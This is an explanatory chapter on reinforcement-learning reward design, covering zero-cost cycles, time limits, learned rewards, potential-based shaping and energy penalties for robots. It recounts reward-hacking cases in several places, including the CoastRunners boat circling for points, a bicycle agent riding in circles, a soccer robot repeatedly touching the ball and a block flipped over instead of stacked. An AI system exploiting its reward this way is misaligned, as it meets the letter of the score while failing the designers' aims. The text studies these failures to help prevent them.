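If staying costs 0, the last condition fails. Leaving still costs 2, so the best policy never finishes. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (Francis-Staite, 2022) describes the general form, a zero-cost cycle, in which the agent keeps returning to the same state without incurring any cost. The vacuum cleaner that shuttles between two clean squares without a movement penalty is in such a cycle, as is one that sits still and never docks.

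A zero-cost cycle can also mislead the planning calculation. Let J be the lowest cost from the starting state. It must equal the cheaper of leaving and staying one more step:

J = min(2, 0 + J)

Every number up to 2 satisfies this equation. Value iteration, a standard method that starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly, stays at 0 if the guess is 0 and settles at 2 if the guess is 5. Bertsekas (2017) proves in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that this behavior is typical. Within a suitable class of solutions, the smallest is the lowest cost over all policies, and the largest is the lowest cost over proper policies. Value iteration may approach either, depending on the starting guess.

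The remedy is to give every step before the end a small positive cost. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) raise any cost below ε to ε. Never finishing then has an infinite total cost, however small ε is. The equation becomes J = min(2, ε + J), whose only solution is J = 2, so the agent leaves.

The charge can also change the agent's route. Suppose one route to the dock takes 100 steps and costs 1 in total, and another takes 10 steps and costs 2. Adding δ to every step makes the totals 1 + 100δ and 2 + 10δ, so the long route has the lower total only while δ is below 1/90, or about 0.011. Bertsekas shows that as δ shrinks to zero, the lowest cost approaches that of the best proper policy. In the staying-or-leaving example that cost is 2, which is worse than the unrestricted minimum of 0 but is the right target for a designer who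 wants the job finished.

The 1991 conditions exclude zero-cost cycles, and later work removed that restriction. Bertsekas and Huizhen Yu used the small added cost for finite problems in 2013, and Bertsekas's 2017 paper extends the method to infinitely many states when costs are never negative. Cohen and colleagues apply it to an agent that must learn how its actions change the state. They set the added cost, ε, to the square of the number of states times the number of actions, divided by the number of runs. With 10 states, 4 actions and 40,000 runs, ε is 0.01.

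Discounting weakens the guarantee. Hansen points out that a policy that cycles forever then has a finite cost, which may be lower than the cost of reaching the goal. With γ at 0.99, staying forever at ε per step costs only 100ε, so an agent facing an exit cost of 2 leaves only if ε exceeds 0.02. A discount of 0.99 is mathematically equivalent to a 1% chance that the run ends by itself after each step. The calculated cost of waiting is low because it assumes that the wait will last only 100 steps on average.

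### The agent that never called the simulator

In *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024) had to deal with an agent that could avoid finishing its task without penalty. They wanted to optimise designs such as the position of an indoor antenna or the magnets that shield a particle detector. Simulating a design takes a lot of computing time, so small neural networks imitate the simulator near the current design, and the optimisation uses their estimates of which changes would help. At each step, the agent decides whether to call the simulator and retrain the networks or keep using them as they are.

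The simplest reward subtracts 1 point for each simulator call and gives 0 otherwise. An agent that never calls the simulator therefore gets the highest possible score, zero, whether or not the design reaches its target. A run ends when the design reaches the target, after 1,000 steps, or when the agent has used its L calls. L was 50 in most of the experiments and 30 in the particle physics one.

Bakker and colleagues added a penalty at the end of every unfinished run. If time runs out after l calls, the agent loses a further (L − l) + 1 points. If it has used all L calls, it loses 1 more. Both cases give the same total:

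−l − (L − l) − 1 = −L − 1

With L at 50, every unfinished run scores −51 and every finished run scores at least −50. An agent that makes no calls and runs out of time now gets the lowest possible score.

This ranks single runs correctly, but training maximises the average over many runs. A policy that reaches the target in 10 calls in 90% of runs and times out in the rest averages 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−51) = −14.1. A policy that always reaches the target in 15 calls averages −15, so the less reliable policy scores higher. A designer who cares more about finishing needs a larger penalty. If unfinished runs scored −101, the averages would be −19.1 and −15, and the reliable policy would score higher.

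The penalty also depends on Bakker and colleagues' choice not to discount future rewards (γ = 1). With γ at 0.99, a loss of 51 points after 1,000 steps would count as a loss of about 0.002 points at the start, while calling the simulator on the first step would still subtract a full point. The agent could again get close to the best possible score by never calling the simulator.

Because all unfinished runs get the same reward, an agent that can no longer reach the target gains nothing by saving calls. A reward for giving up honestly could fix this. The design worked for these tasks. On the antenna problem, the trained policies needed 7 or 8 calls on average, compared with 23 for an earlier method. Bakker and colleagues estimate that training a policy would take about 1,500 calls, and that the policy would save that many after roughly 100 optimisations.

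### Two meanings of a time limit

A time limit may be part of the task, as in a 90-minute football match, or it may only be a training convenience, used because frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the two cases need different treatment.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs information about how much time is left. In one published example, an agent can stay in a safe state for 0 points or jump for 1 point into a trap where it loses 1 point at every later step. The best policy is to stay until the last moment and then jump. Without information about the time left, the best the agent can do is stay put throughout.

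In another example, an agent wastes moves on goals it cannot reach in time. Each run in a small grid lasts at most three steps. One goal is worth 50 points and another 20, each move loses 1 point, and standing still loses none. An agent that is given the remaining time heads for the nearest goal if it can get there and otherwise stands still. The standard agent always sets off for the nearest goal, even when it is too far away. The movement penalty is correct, but during training the standard agent cannot tell situations with one step left from situations with three, so it treats goals as reachable when they are not.

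Letting an agent know the deadline has side effects. A simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall. Such an agent may also take more risks as the deadline approaches, because the episode will end before the consequences can reduce its reward. A designer who wants the robot still standing afterwards has to include that in the reward for the final state.

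If the time limit exists only for training, the agent should learn as though the run continued. Many algorithms estimate the value of a step by adding its reward to the discounted estimate for the next state, which is zero if the task has truly ended. If the algorithm also uses zero at a time limit, it learns that no reward can follow an arbitrary moment. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns 1 point per step forever is in a state worth 100, but the algorithm values the last step before the cut-off at 1. When every step loses a point, the algorithm overestimates instead, valuing a state worth −100 at −1.

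Pardo and colleagues correct this by adding the next state's estimated value even when time runs out. With this change, the one-legged robot hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours, after training on episodes of only 200 steps. In the grid with two goals, the corrected agent always went for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy without a time limit. Kobayashi notes that newer versions of common test environments report time limits separately from other endings.

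### When the reward is learned

A designer who learns a reward function from human behaviour may never decide whether its rewards are positive or negative. In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, a common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

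Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that this acts as a hidden survival bonus. Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The discriminator gives about 0.30 points for the step from state 1 to state 2, 0.48 for reaching the goal and nothing for going back. With γ at 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 points and the agent's earns 1.06. The expert's route would earn more only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63%.

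The bonus can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so it carried no information about the expert. On the one-legged robot, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is most of that task. On a robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 demonstrations.

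The alternative reward, log D, is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end runs early. A third formula can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's actions from the expert's, so the rewards are mostly negative. Agents then often learn to end runs early instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by also learning a reward for the time after the task ends. They add a marked end state to both the expert's runs and the agent's, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If that state earns r at every step, ending is worth γr/(1 − γ), or 99r when the discount γ is 0.99, instead of an automatic zero. Using this formula directly made training less stable, so they let the agent learn the value from the added states. The corrected method quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from human demonstrations.

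Learning a reward function from human preferences can also leave it unclear whether the agent should end the task. People compare two short segments of behaviour, and the usual model assumes that their choice depends probabilistically on the difference between the segments' total rewards. If both segments have n steps, adding c to every reward raises both totals by cn and leaves the difference unchanged. The model therefore predicts the same choices for a reward of −1 per step as for +1 per step, though the first sends the agent to the goal and the second keeps it away. Knox and colleagues tested this model with both human and simulated preferences in grid worlds with variable run lengths, and found that it performed catastrophically unless they added a stopgap.

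They suggest this may partly explain why researchers often force every run to the same length, which makes the missing constant harmless. Training chatbots on human preferences usually avoids the problem similarly. The algorithm treats each reply as a complete one-step task, so the constant adds the same amount to every reply.

Knox and colleagues instead model people's choices as based on regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and walks two steps in each of two segments, towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. Both segments total −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4, because the agent walking away must also retrace its steps. Adding 2 points per step would make walking away the better behaviour and change which segment people are expected to prefer, so enough comparisons reveal which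 actions are optimal. The model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that if people do judge by regret, what the usual method treats as a learned reward is actually how much each action loses compared with the best action in the same state. The best action scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. Using these exact scores as a reward is a case of potential-based shaping, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This may be why the usual method often works despite its doubtful assumption about people.

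Learned scores are approximate, however, and an error matters if it makes a loop's total score positive. In the grid world, a step towards the goal should score 0 and a step back −2. If both estimates are 1.5 points too high, they become 1.5 and −0.5, and the agent gains a point each time it goes back and forth. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest learned score in each state, without adding up future scores. The agent then keeps walking towards the goal, because an equal error in every score doesn't change which action scores highest.

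## Rewarding progress without paying for repetition

Designers also create such loops by hand, usually while trying to make a task easier to learn. An agent that earns reward only at the goal has nothing to learn from until it reaches it. If the goal takes ten correct actions in a row and each step offers four choices, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). If each correct action earned an immediate reward, the agent could learn the actions one at a time, in about four tries each.

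Researchers call these extra rewards reward shaping, a term borrowed from psychology. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and then for bringing them. The owner changes what earns a reward as the dog improves, because a dog rewarded for every visit to the closet might never leave it. Parr doubts that constant adjustment is practical with robots, but a fixed reward function keeps rewarding the early stages.

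### A bicycle, a soccer player and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

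The agent can repeatedly earn the reward for approaching the goal. Suppose the goal is far away, and the agent earns one point for each metre it moves closer and loses none for moving away. On a circular lap with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle moves about 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres back, so the agent gains about 40 points per lap and ends where it began.

The same mechanism appears in Parr's story about a soccer robot. The designer wants the robot to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. It can keep collecting the reward because it can break and renew contact in an instant. Parr doesn't give a date, identify the robot or report any scores, so the story is much weaker evidence than the bicycle case.

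OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

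The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared and collect their reward again. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. This was not a failure to learn, because no boat could score as much by completing the course in the normal way.

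### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the extra reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. (A run that ends needs one extra condition.)

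Suppose a robot has to go from A to B to C and then into its dock, which ends the run. From C it can also go back to A. Each move loses 1 point, except the move into the dock, which earns 10. For now, rewards are not discounted. A plain bonus adds 3 points to each move from A to B or from B to C. The alternative is to give A, B, C and the dock potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 0.

| Move | No shaping | Plain bonus | Potential |
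|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C back to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| C to dock | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Total for one lap, A to A | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Total for the direct route to the dock | 8 | 14 | 8 |

With the plain bonus, the robot gains 3 points on every lap and does best by never docking. Discounting doesn't fix this. With γ at 0.99, circling forever is worth about 101 points, while docking directly is worth about 13.8. With potentials, the robot gets the same encouragement on the way to C but loses everything it gained when it goes back to A.

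The cancellation also works with discounting. At 0.99 the three extra rewards on a lap are 2.97, 2.94 and −6, and their discounted sum is 2.97 + 0.99 × 2.94 − 0.9801 × 6 = 0. On any path from s₀ to s_N, each potential in between appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the two ends remain:

total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In a discounted run that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. The second term depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

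Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof in a different form. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

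Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the first equation with R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q, so Q − Φ gives the action values of the shaped task. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. The same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one.

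The proof also suggests setting Φ(s) to the best return available from s, which lets the agent find the best action by looking one move ahead. In the example, those values are 8, 9 and 10 for A, B and C, so the three moves on the direct route earn 0 each and going back from C to A earns −3. A designer rarely knows these values, but a rough estimate can be enough to guide learning. Klassen describes a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential there is minus the approximate number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A bad potential is less harmful than a bad bonus, but Parr warns that it can still slow learning and waste exploration.

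Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward that isn't of this form may make a suboptimal policy look best. A plain bonus can still be harmless. In the robot example, a bonus below 1.5 points leaves each lap with a loss, so the robot still docks. But to work out that limit, the designer has to know which loop in the task loses the fewest points, and the agents in the bicycle and boat examples both found loops that nobody had considered.

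### What happens to the potential when a run ends

When a run stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer vanishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can reverse the agent's choice. One action leads to an end state that earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Another leads to an end state that earns 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of zero, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first action and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it picks the action that earns nothing whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

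The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends. The choice is then between 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move instead, but that only shifts the problem one step back, because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials.

Setting the final potential to zero takes back the points the robot collected on the way, however the run ends. In the table, this is why docking earns 4 points instead of 10: the robot had already collected 6. If it could keep those 6 points after falling down the stairs, the designer would have added a reward for failing close to the dock.

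Grześ applies the same rule to runs that stop after a fixed number of steps. The state where a run stops gets a potential of zero in that run, and can keep its usual potential in others. Setting it to zero is right when the algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending. When the limit exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the algorithm learn as though the run continued. In that case, the state should keep its usual potential.

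### What potentials cannot repair

Shaping with a potential preserves the best policies of the base reward, even when those policies are bad. The vacuum cleaner that earned the same for idling as for shuttling between two clean squares still does after shaping, because both totals change by the same amount. If the dish-carrying robot's reward omits care, a well-chosen potential helps it learn more quickly to carry dishes carelessly.

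*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets in the CoastRunners boat race as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That description fits if finishing the race is the base reward and the targets are added to it. But the agent trained on the game's score, which came from the targets. If that score is the base reward, adding a potential-based reward for distance along the course would leave circling in the lagoon as the best policy. If the targets were turned into a potential and there were no other reward, every policy would be equally good, including staying at the starting line. The designer has to reward finishing before a potential can help the boat finish.

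### Paying once

A simpler way to stop repetition is to give each bonus only once. In the three-state example, the direct route then earns 14 points and a route with one extra lap earns 11, so the robot docks without circling.

One-time bonuses can still distort the route. Add a shortcut from A straight to the dock, worth 9 points. It beats the long route, which is worth 8 without shaping:

| Reward | A, B, C, dock | One lap, then dock | Shortcut |
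|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Bonus every time | 14 | 17 | 9 |
| Bonus once | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| Potential | 8 | 5 | 9 |

With one-time bonuses, the robot takes a longer route to collect them. This is the error Grześ found. Without discounting, a one-time bonus of 3 per checkpoint is equivalent to a potential of 3 for each checkpoint reached so far, except that the robot keeps the points when the run ends. Keeping the points does no harm if every acceptable route passes all the checkpoints, as on a racecourse, but it matters if the checkpoints are only the designer's guess at a good route.

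The state also needs to record which bonuses the agent has already collected, or two situations that look identical to the agent will give different rewards. Klassen describes a version of the grid where the agent must pick up numbered flags in order, and the state includes the flags picked up so far. The potential can then rise with each flag, which rewards progress at every stage without changing the best route.

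Some bonuses reward the agent for exploring rather than for approaching a goal. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for converting such bonuses into potential form. In two small test environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

A third option is to let progress count for so little that no amount of it can outweigh the goal. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, used this kind of scoring to evolve programs for simulated soccer teams for the 1998 RoboCup competition. Getting near the ball could improve a player's score by at most a thousandth of a point, and kicking it by at most a hundredth. A goal was worth one point, and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. Once a team could score goals, the smaller items hardly affected which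 programs survived. The team finished in the middle of the rankings, with a win, a loss and a draw. Andre and Teller don't report evolving a team without the progress scores, so the paper doesn't show how much those scores helped.

Some advice doesn't translate into a potential. "Push the cart the way the pole is leaning" recommends an action, whereas a potential rates states. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) examined a published method that learns a potential from such advice during training. They found an error in its proof, which meant that bad advice could leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. The original experiments had not tested for this. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative keeps the advice out of the reward. It biases the agent towards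 the advised actions at first and reduces that bias to zero over time.

### A running humanoid

Most tests of potentials have used grids and other small problems, where they often speed up learning a great deal. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested them on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, with ten leg joints to control. The base reward gave credit for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalized things like high torque and falling. They added terms for staying upright, keeping the body at a set height, and holding the legs straight and symmetrical. One version rewarded good posture at every step, as is usual in robotics, and the other turned the same three terms into potentials.

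Jeon and colleagues trained each version ten times and compared them on the base reward alone. The version with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and reached a slightly higher final reward. Its results also varied less between runs, with a final variance of 0.946, against 1.905 for ordinary shaping and 2.025 for no shaping.

The larger difference appeared when they multiplied the weight of each shaping term by factors from 0.1 to 10. The results with potential-based shaping changed little. With ordinary shaping, high weights led the robot to perfect its posture and neglect running. A large reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the robot with ordinary shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.60 metres the designers had picked. With potential-based shaping, it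 ran at 0.639 metres and scored higher on the base reward.

The theorem doesn't fully cover this experiment. Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping term because training was unstable with it, although the agent still used a discount of 0.99. The extra reward was Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals the proper shaping term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). The added term rewards good posture at every step, at one hundredth of the potential's weight. In the three-state loop, the same change would give the robot about 0.09 points of extra reward per lap. That is harmless when each move loses a point, but it would be enough to start the robot circling if moves had no penalty and reaching the dock earned no reward.

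Without shaping, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. Jeon and colleagues think the inward stance helped the robot avoid falls early in training and then persisted. The theorem also gives no reason to expect this improvement, since potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy. But practical training often stops short of the best policy, so a potential can change which policy the agent ends up with.

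### Rewarding only the outcome

A designer can also avoid the whole problem by giving reward only at the end. With such a sparse reward, the agent has no intermediate rewards to collect and can choose its own method. That freedom is valuable when the designer is wrong about good technique, as with the idea that the running robot should keep its body upright.

The main argument against sparse rewards is that an agent is very unlikely to find them. Discounting adds to the problem by shrinking a distant reward to almost nothing. A shaping reward based on a potential function can give the agent information about that distant reward earlier without changing the goal.

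A reward for the outcome can also describe the wrong outcome. Krakovna and colleagues recount a task in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. The failure came from a poor description of a stacked block, not from rewarding repetition. A sparse reward also doesn't protect against omitted costs.

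Designers can sometimes reward only the final result and make that result easier to reach. Andre and Teller's teams first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. They then faced players who stood still and kicked the ball away, and only teams that scored against those players met the 1997 champions. Early stages like these give a beginner some chance of success while still rewarding only the result. If the agent still never succeeds, a potential is the safer reward to add, though a one-time bonus is enough when every good route passes the same checkpoints.

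## Setting the size of a cost on movement or energy

Unlike a shaping potential, which doesn't change the best policy, a penalty on movement or energy is meant to change it, so its size matters. In the two-square vacuum world, where clean floor stays clean, any penalty between zero and 998 points per move gave the same good behaviour. If the floor gets dirty again, the range of penalties that produce good behaviour is much narrower.

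### When the dirt comes back

An exercise in *Intelligent Agents*, labelled "Small children", gives each clean square a 10% chance of becoming dirty at each step. Suppose the agent cleans instantly, earns a point per clean square per step and loses c points per move. The square it stands on is always clean and earns 1 point per step, so the agent only has to decide how often to visit the other square. It can't see that square, so it can only base this decision on the time since its last visit.

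A square that the agent left clean is still clean after j steps with probability 0.9ʲ. If the agent switches squares every k steps, the unattended square earns on average

0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵏ = 9(1 − 0.9ᵏ)

between one move and the next. Subtracting the cost of one move and dividing by k gives the net gain per step:

(9(1 − 0.9ᵏ) − c)/k

The best interval is 1 step when c is 0, 5 steps when c is 1 and 18 steps when c is 5. The sum approaches 9 but never reaches it, so if c is 9 or more, every trip loses more reward than it gains and the agent should never move.

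Now suppose that a move really costs the designer 1 point, but the reward function contains some other number:

| Cost per move in the reward | Steps between moves | True net gain per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.37 |
| 9 or more | Never moves | 0 |

A rough estimate of the cost is good enough here, because halving or doubling the right value loses at most about 4% of the gain. Leaving the cost out gives a worse result than never moving, and overestimating it ninefold loses the whole benefit of the second square.

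### Why the best control is often all or nothing

The vacuum cleaner either moves or stays put, while a robot's motor can also push gently. Yet trained agents in simulation often switch between full force in one direction and full force in the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) explain this behavior with a standard result from control theory.

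Let the state s change at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where a is the motor command and lies between −1 and 1. Over time the agent collects r(s) − c(a), where r is the reward for the state and c is the cost of control. Pontryagin's maximum principle then implies that the best command at each moment maximises

b·a − c(a)

where b is the future reward that an extra unit of push would bring at that moment.

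Without a control cost, this expression is a straight line in a, so its highest point is at one end. The agent pushes fully forwards if b is positive and fully backwards if b is negative, however small b is. If the cost equals the size of the command, switching off is best whenever b lies between −1 and 1, and full force is best outside that range. With a quadratic cost, a², each extra bit of push costs more than the one before. The best command is then b/2, up to the limit of 1:

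| Future reward per unit of push, b | No control cost | Cost equal to the size of a | Cost a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A driver who must reach the next junction and stop there as quickly as possible faces the first kind of problem, and the solution is full throttle followed by full brake. The argument holds only if the command affects the state linearly, as in the formula above. It doesn't determine the command when b is zero, because all commands then tie, as idling and shuttling did for the vacuum cleaner. A quadratic cost would break the tie in favour of doing nothing.

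Learning algorithms usually draw each motor command from a bell-shaped distribution, which allows any strength. Seyde and colleagues replaced it with a distribution that allows only the two extremes, and trained both versions with four algorithms on simulated tasks such as walking, running and balancing a pole. The restricted agents generally did as well as the ordinary ones, which had also learned to use mostly extreme commands, especially in walking and four-legged running. The ordinary agents used gentle commands when holding the pole upright, a task whose reward includes a control cost.

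The restricted agents also performed about as well as the unrestricted ones with changed masses, delays and noisy sensors. One likely reason is that a heavy body smooths out rapid changes in force. The simulations don't model wear, so the scores leave out the damage that constant switching would do to real gears and motors.

### Penalty weights on robots

Most designers of robot controllers therefore subtract a weighted penalty for effort. The size of this penalty is hard to judge from the weight alone. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains several commercial robots in simulation, gives up to 1.5 points for matching the commanded forward and sideways speed. On the four-legged robots, it multiplies the sum of the squared joint torques by 0.0002. If each of twelve joints exerts 10 newton-metres, the penalty is 0.24 points. At 25 newton-metres, it is 1.5 points and cancels the whole reward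 for speed. For a two-legged robot, the paper also deducts 200 points, before scaling, when a run ends in failure, to discourage the robot from falling over to save effort.

A control term in the reward may have little effect. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, tested standard simulated tasks whose rewards include a bonus for gentle control. The bonus lowered average control effort from 37.2 to 27.5 for a humanoid that has to stand, but effort rose slightly, from 26.8 to 29.6, for one that has to walk. When the researchers instead set the algorithm to minimise effort while keeping the task reward near 0.9 out of 1, the standing humanoid learned to put its legs closer together and stood just as well with an effort of only 5.6.

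A well-chosen energy penalty can save power and also lead a robot to use different gaits at different speeds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot using a reward with three main terms: a penalty for missing the target speed, a penalty for mechanical energy and a bonus for staying upright. The reward did not specify a gait. At a target of 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, at 0.9 it trotted and at 1.5 it bounced with all four feet briefly off the ground. The same gaits appeared on the real robot. Without the energy term, the simulated robot tapped its feet at high frequency, which could burn out real motors.

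In simulation, the walking gait used 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for a conventional controller that plans the leg forces from a physical model. The figures were 41.2 and 77.2 for trotting, but the difference was small for bouncing, at 90.7 and 93.9. The gaits also depended on the terrain used in training. Even with the energy term, all ten training runs on perfectly flat ground produced tilted, unstable gaits.

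The survival bonus in this reward is set to cancel the penalty for standing still. The bonus is 20v per step, where v is the target speed, and the robot loses 20 points for each metre per second by which it misses that speed. Standing still therefore earns 20v − 20v = 0. Moving straight ahead at the target speed earns 20v − 0.04P, where P is mechanical power in watts, so it earns more than standing still as long as P is below 500v. At the slowest target speed, that threshold is 187.5 watts. If the reported energy is in joules, the robot needed only about 11 watts. The energy term therefore had little influence on whether the robot walked but strongly affected how it walked. Without the bonus, every step would earn zero or less, which would again favour falling early.

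A more recent simulation experiment shows that a larger energy weight can reduce energy use but make a robot fail more often. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a two-wheeled robot that uses propellers to help it climb steps. They trained five versions from the same starting point, changing only the weight on electrical energy. As the weight rose from 0 to 8, the energy needed to climb one 6-centimetre step fell from 740 to 505 joules. But the share of attempts that cleared a step fell from 52.6% to 39.8% at a weight of 4, hardly changed at 6, and fell to 11.8% at 8.

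Li and colleagues chose a weight of 4, and the real robot climbed two steps in 8 of 10 trials. They trained each version only once, so the exact weight at which performance collapses is uncertain. They compared energy use only between runs that had climbed the same number of steps, a method worth copying because a robot that stops at the bottom would otherwise look very efficient.

What a robot can sense also affects how large a penalty it can tolerate. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, trained a four-legged robot on rough terrain with an energy penalty and a map of the ground around it. On flat ground, it used 56% less energy per unit of weight and distance than a robot trained with a conventional, many-term reward. When they removed the map and kept the penalty, the robot covered too little distance for them to calculate its efficiency. With the map, a robot can save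 its effort for the steps it detects. Without the map, it has to lift its feet high everywhere or accept that it will stumble, and the energy penalty discourages lifting. Even with the map, the robot trained with the penalty mastered somewhat easier terrain than a version trained without the penalty.

### Two reasons for standing still

Bohez and colleagues found a sharp boundary between an energy penalty that was too large and one that was too small. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for forward speed and subtracted its power use in watts, multiplied by a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.003, the robot stood still and used about 55 watts. With a weight of 0.001, it ran at about 1.25 metres per second, fast enough to reach the end of the course early, and used 775 watts. None of the four weights they tried produced the moderate speed they wanted.

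The reported figures suggest that walking could have scored better than standing still at the higher weight of 0.003. In another experiment in the same study, the robot learned to walk at 0.55 metres per second using 143 watts. At the higher weight, that gait would score 0.55 − 0.43 = 0.12 per step, while standing still scores −0.16. The robot had apparently settled on standing still before it learned to walk using so little power.

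The sparse-reward experiments by Seyde and colleagues show the same trap more directly. With an added penalty for control effort, ordinary agents learned to do nothing and scored zero. Agents restricted to full force solved the same tasks, because they couldn't reduce the penalty by using less force and so kept exploring.

A cost on effort that is the right size for a skilled agent can be too large for a beginner. Suppose each attempt subtracts 5 points for effort and success earns 100. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gains 85 points per attempt on average, but a beginner that succeeds 1% of the time loses 4 and learns to stop trying.

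A designer who sees a robot standing still therefore needs to know which case applies. If a known working policy scores higher than standing still, the weight is acceptable and the training needs to change. If standing still scores higher, as it does for the vacuum cleaner with a penalty of 9 points per move, better training will only make the robot stand still more reliably.

### Limits in place of weights

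Instead of a weight, the designer can set a limit, such as an average of at most 2.5 watts. The problem is then to maximise the expected task return R while keeping the expected cost C at or below a limit d. The usual method combines the two in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L = R − λ(C − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ:

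λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

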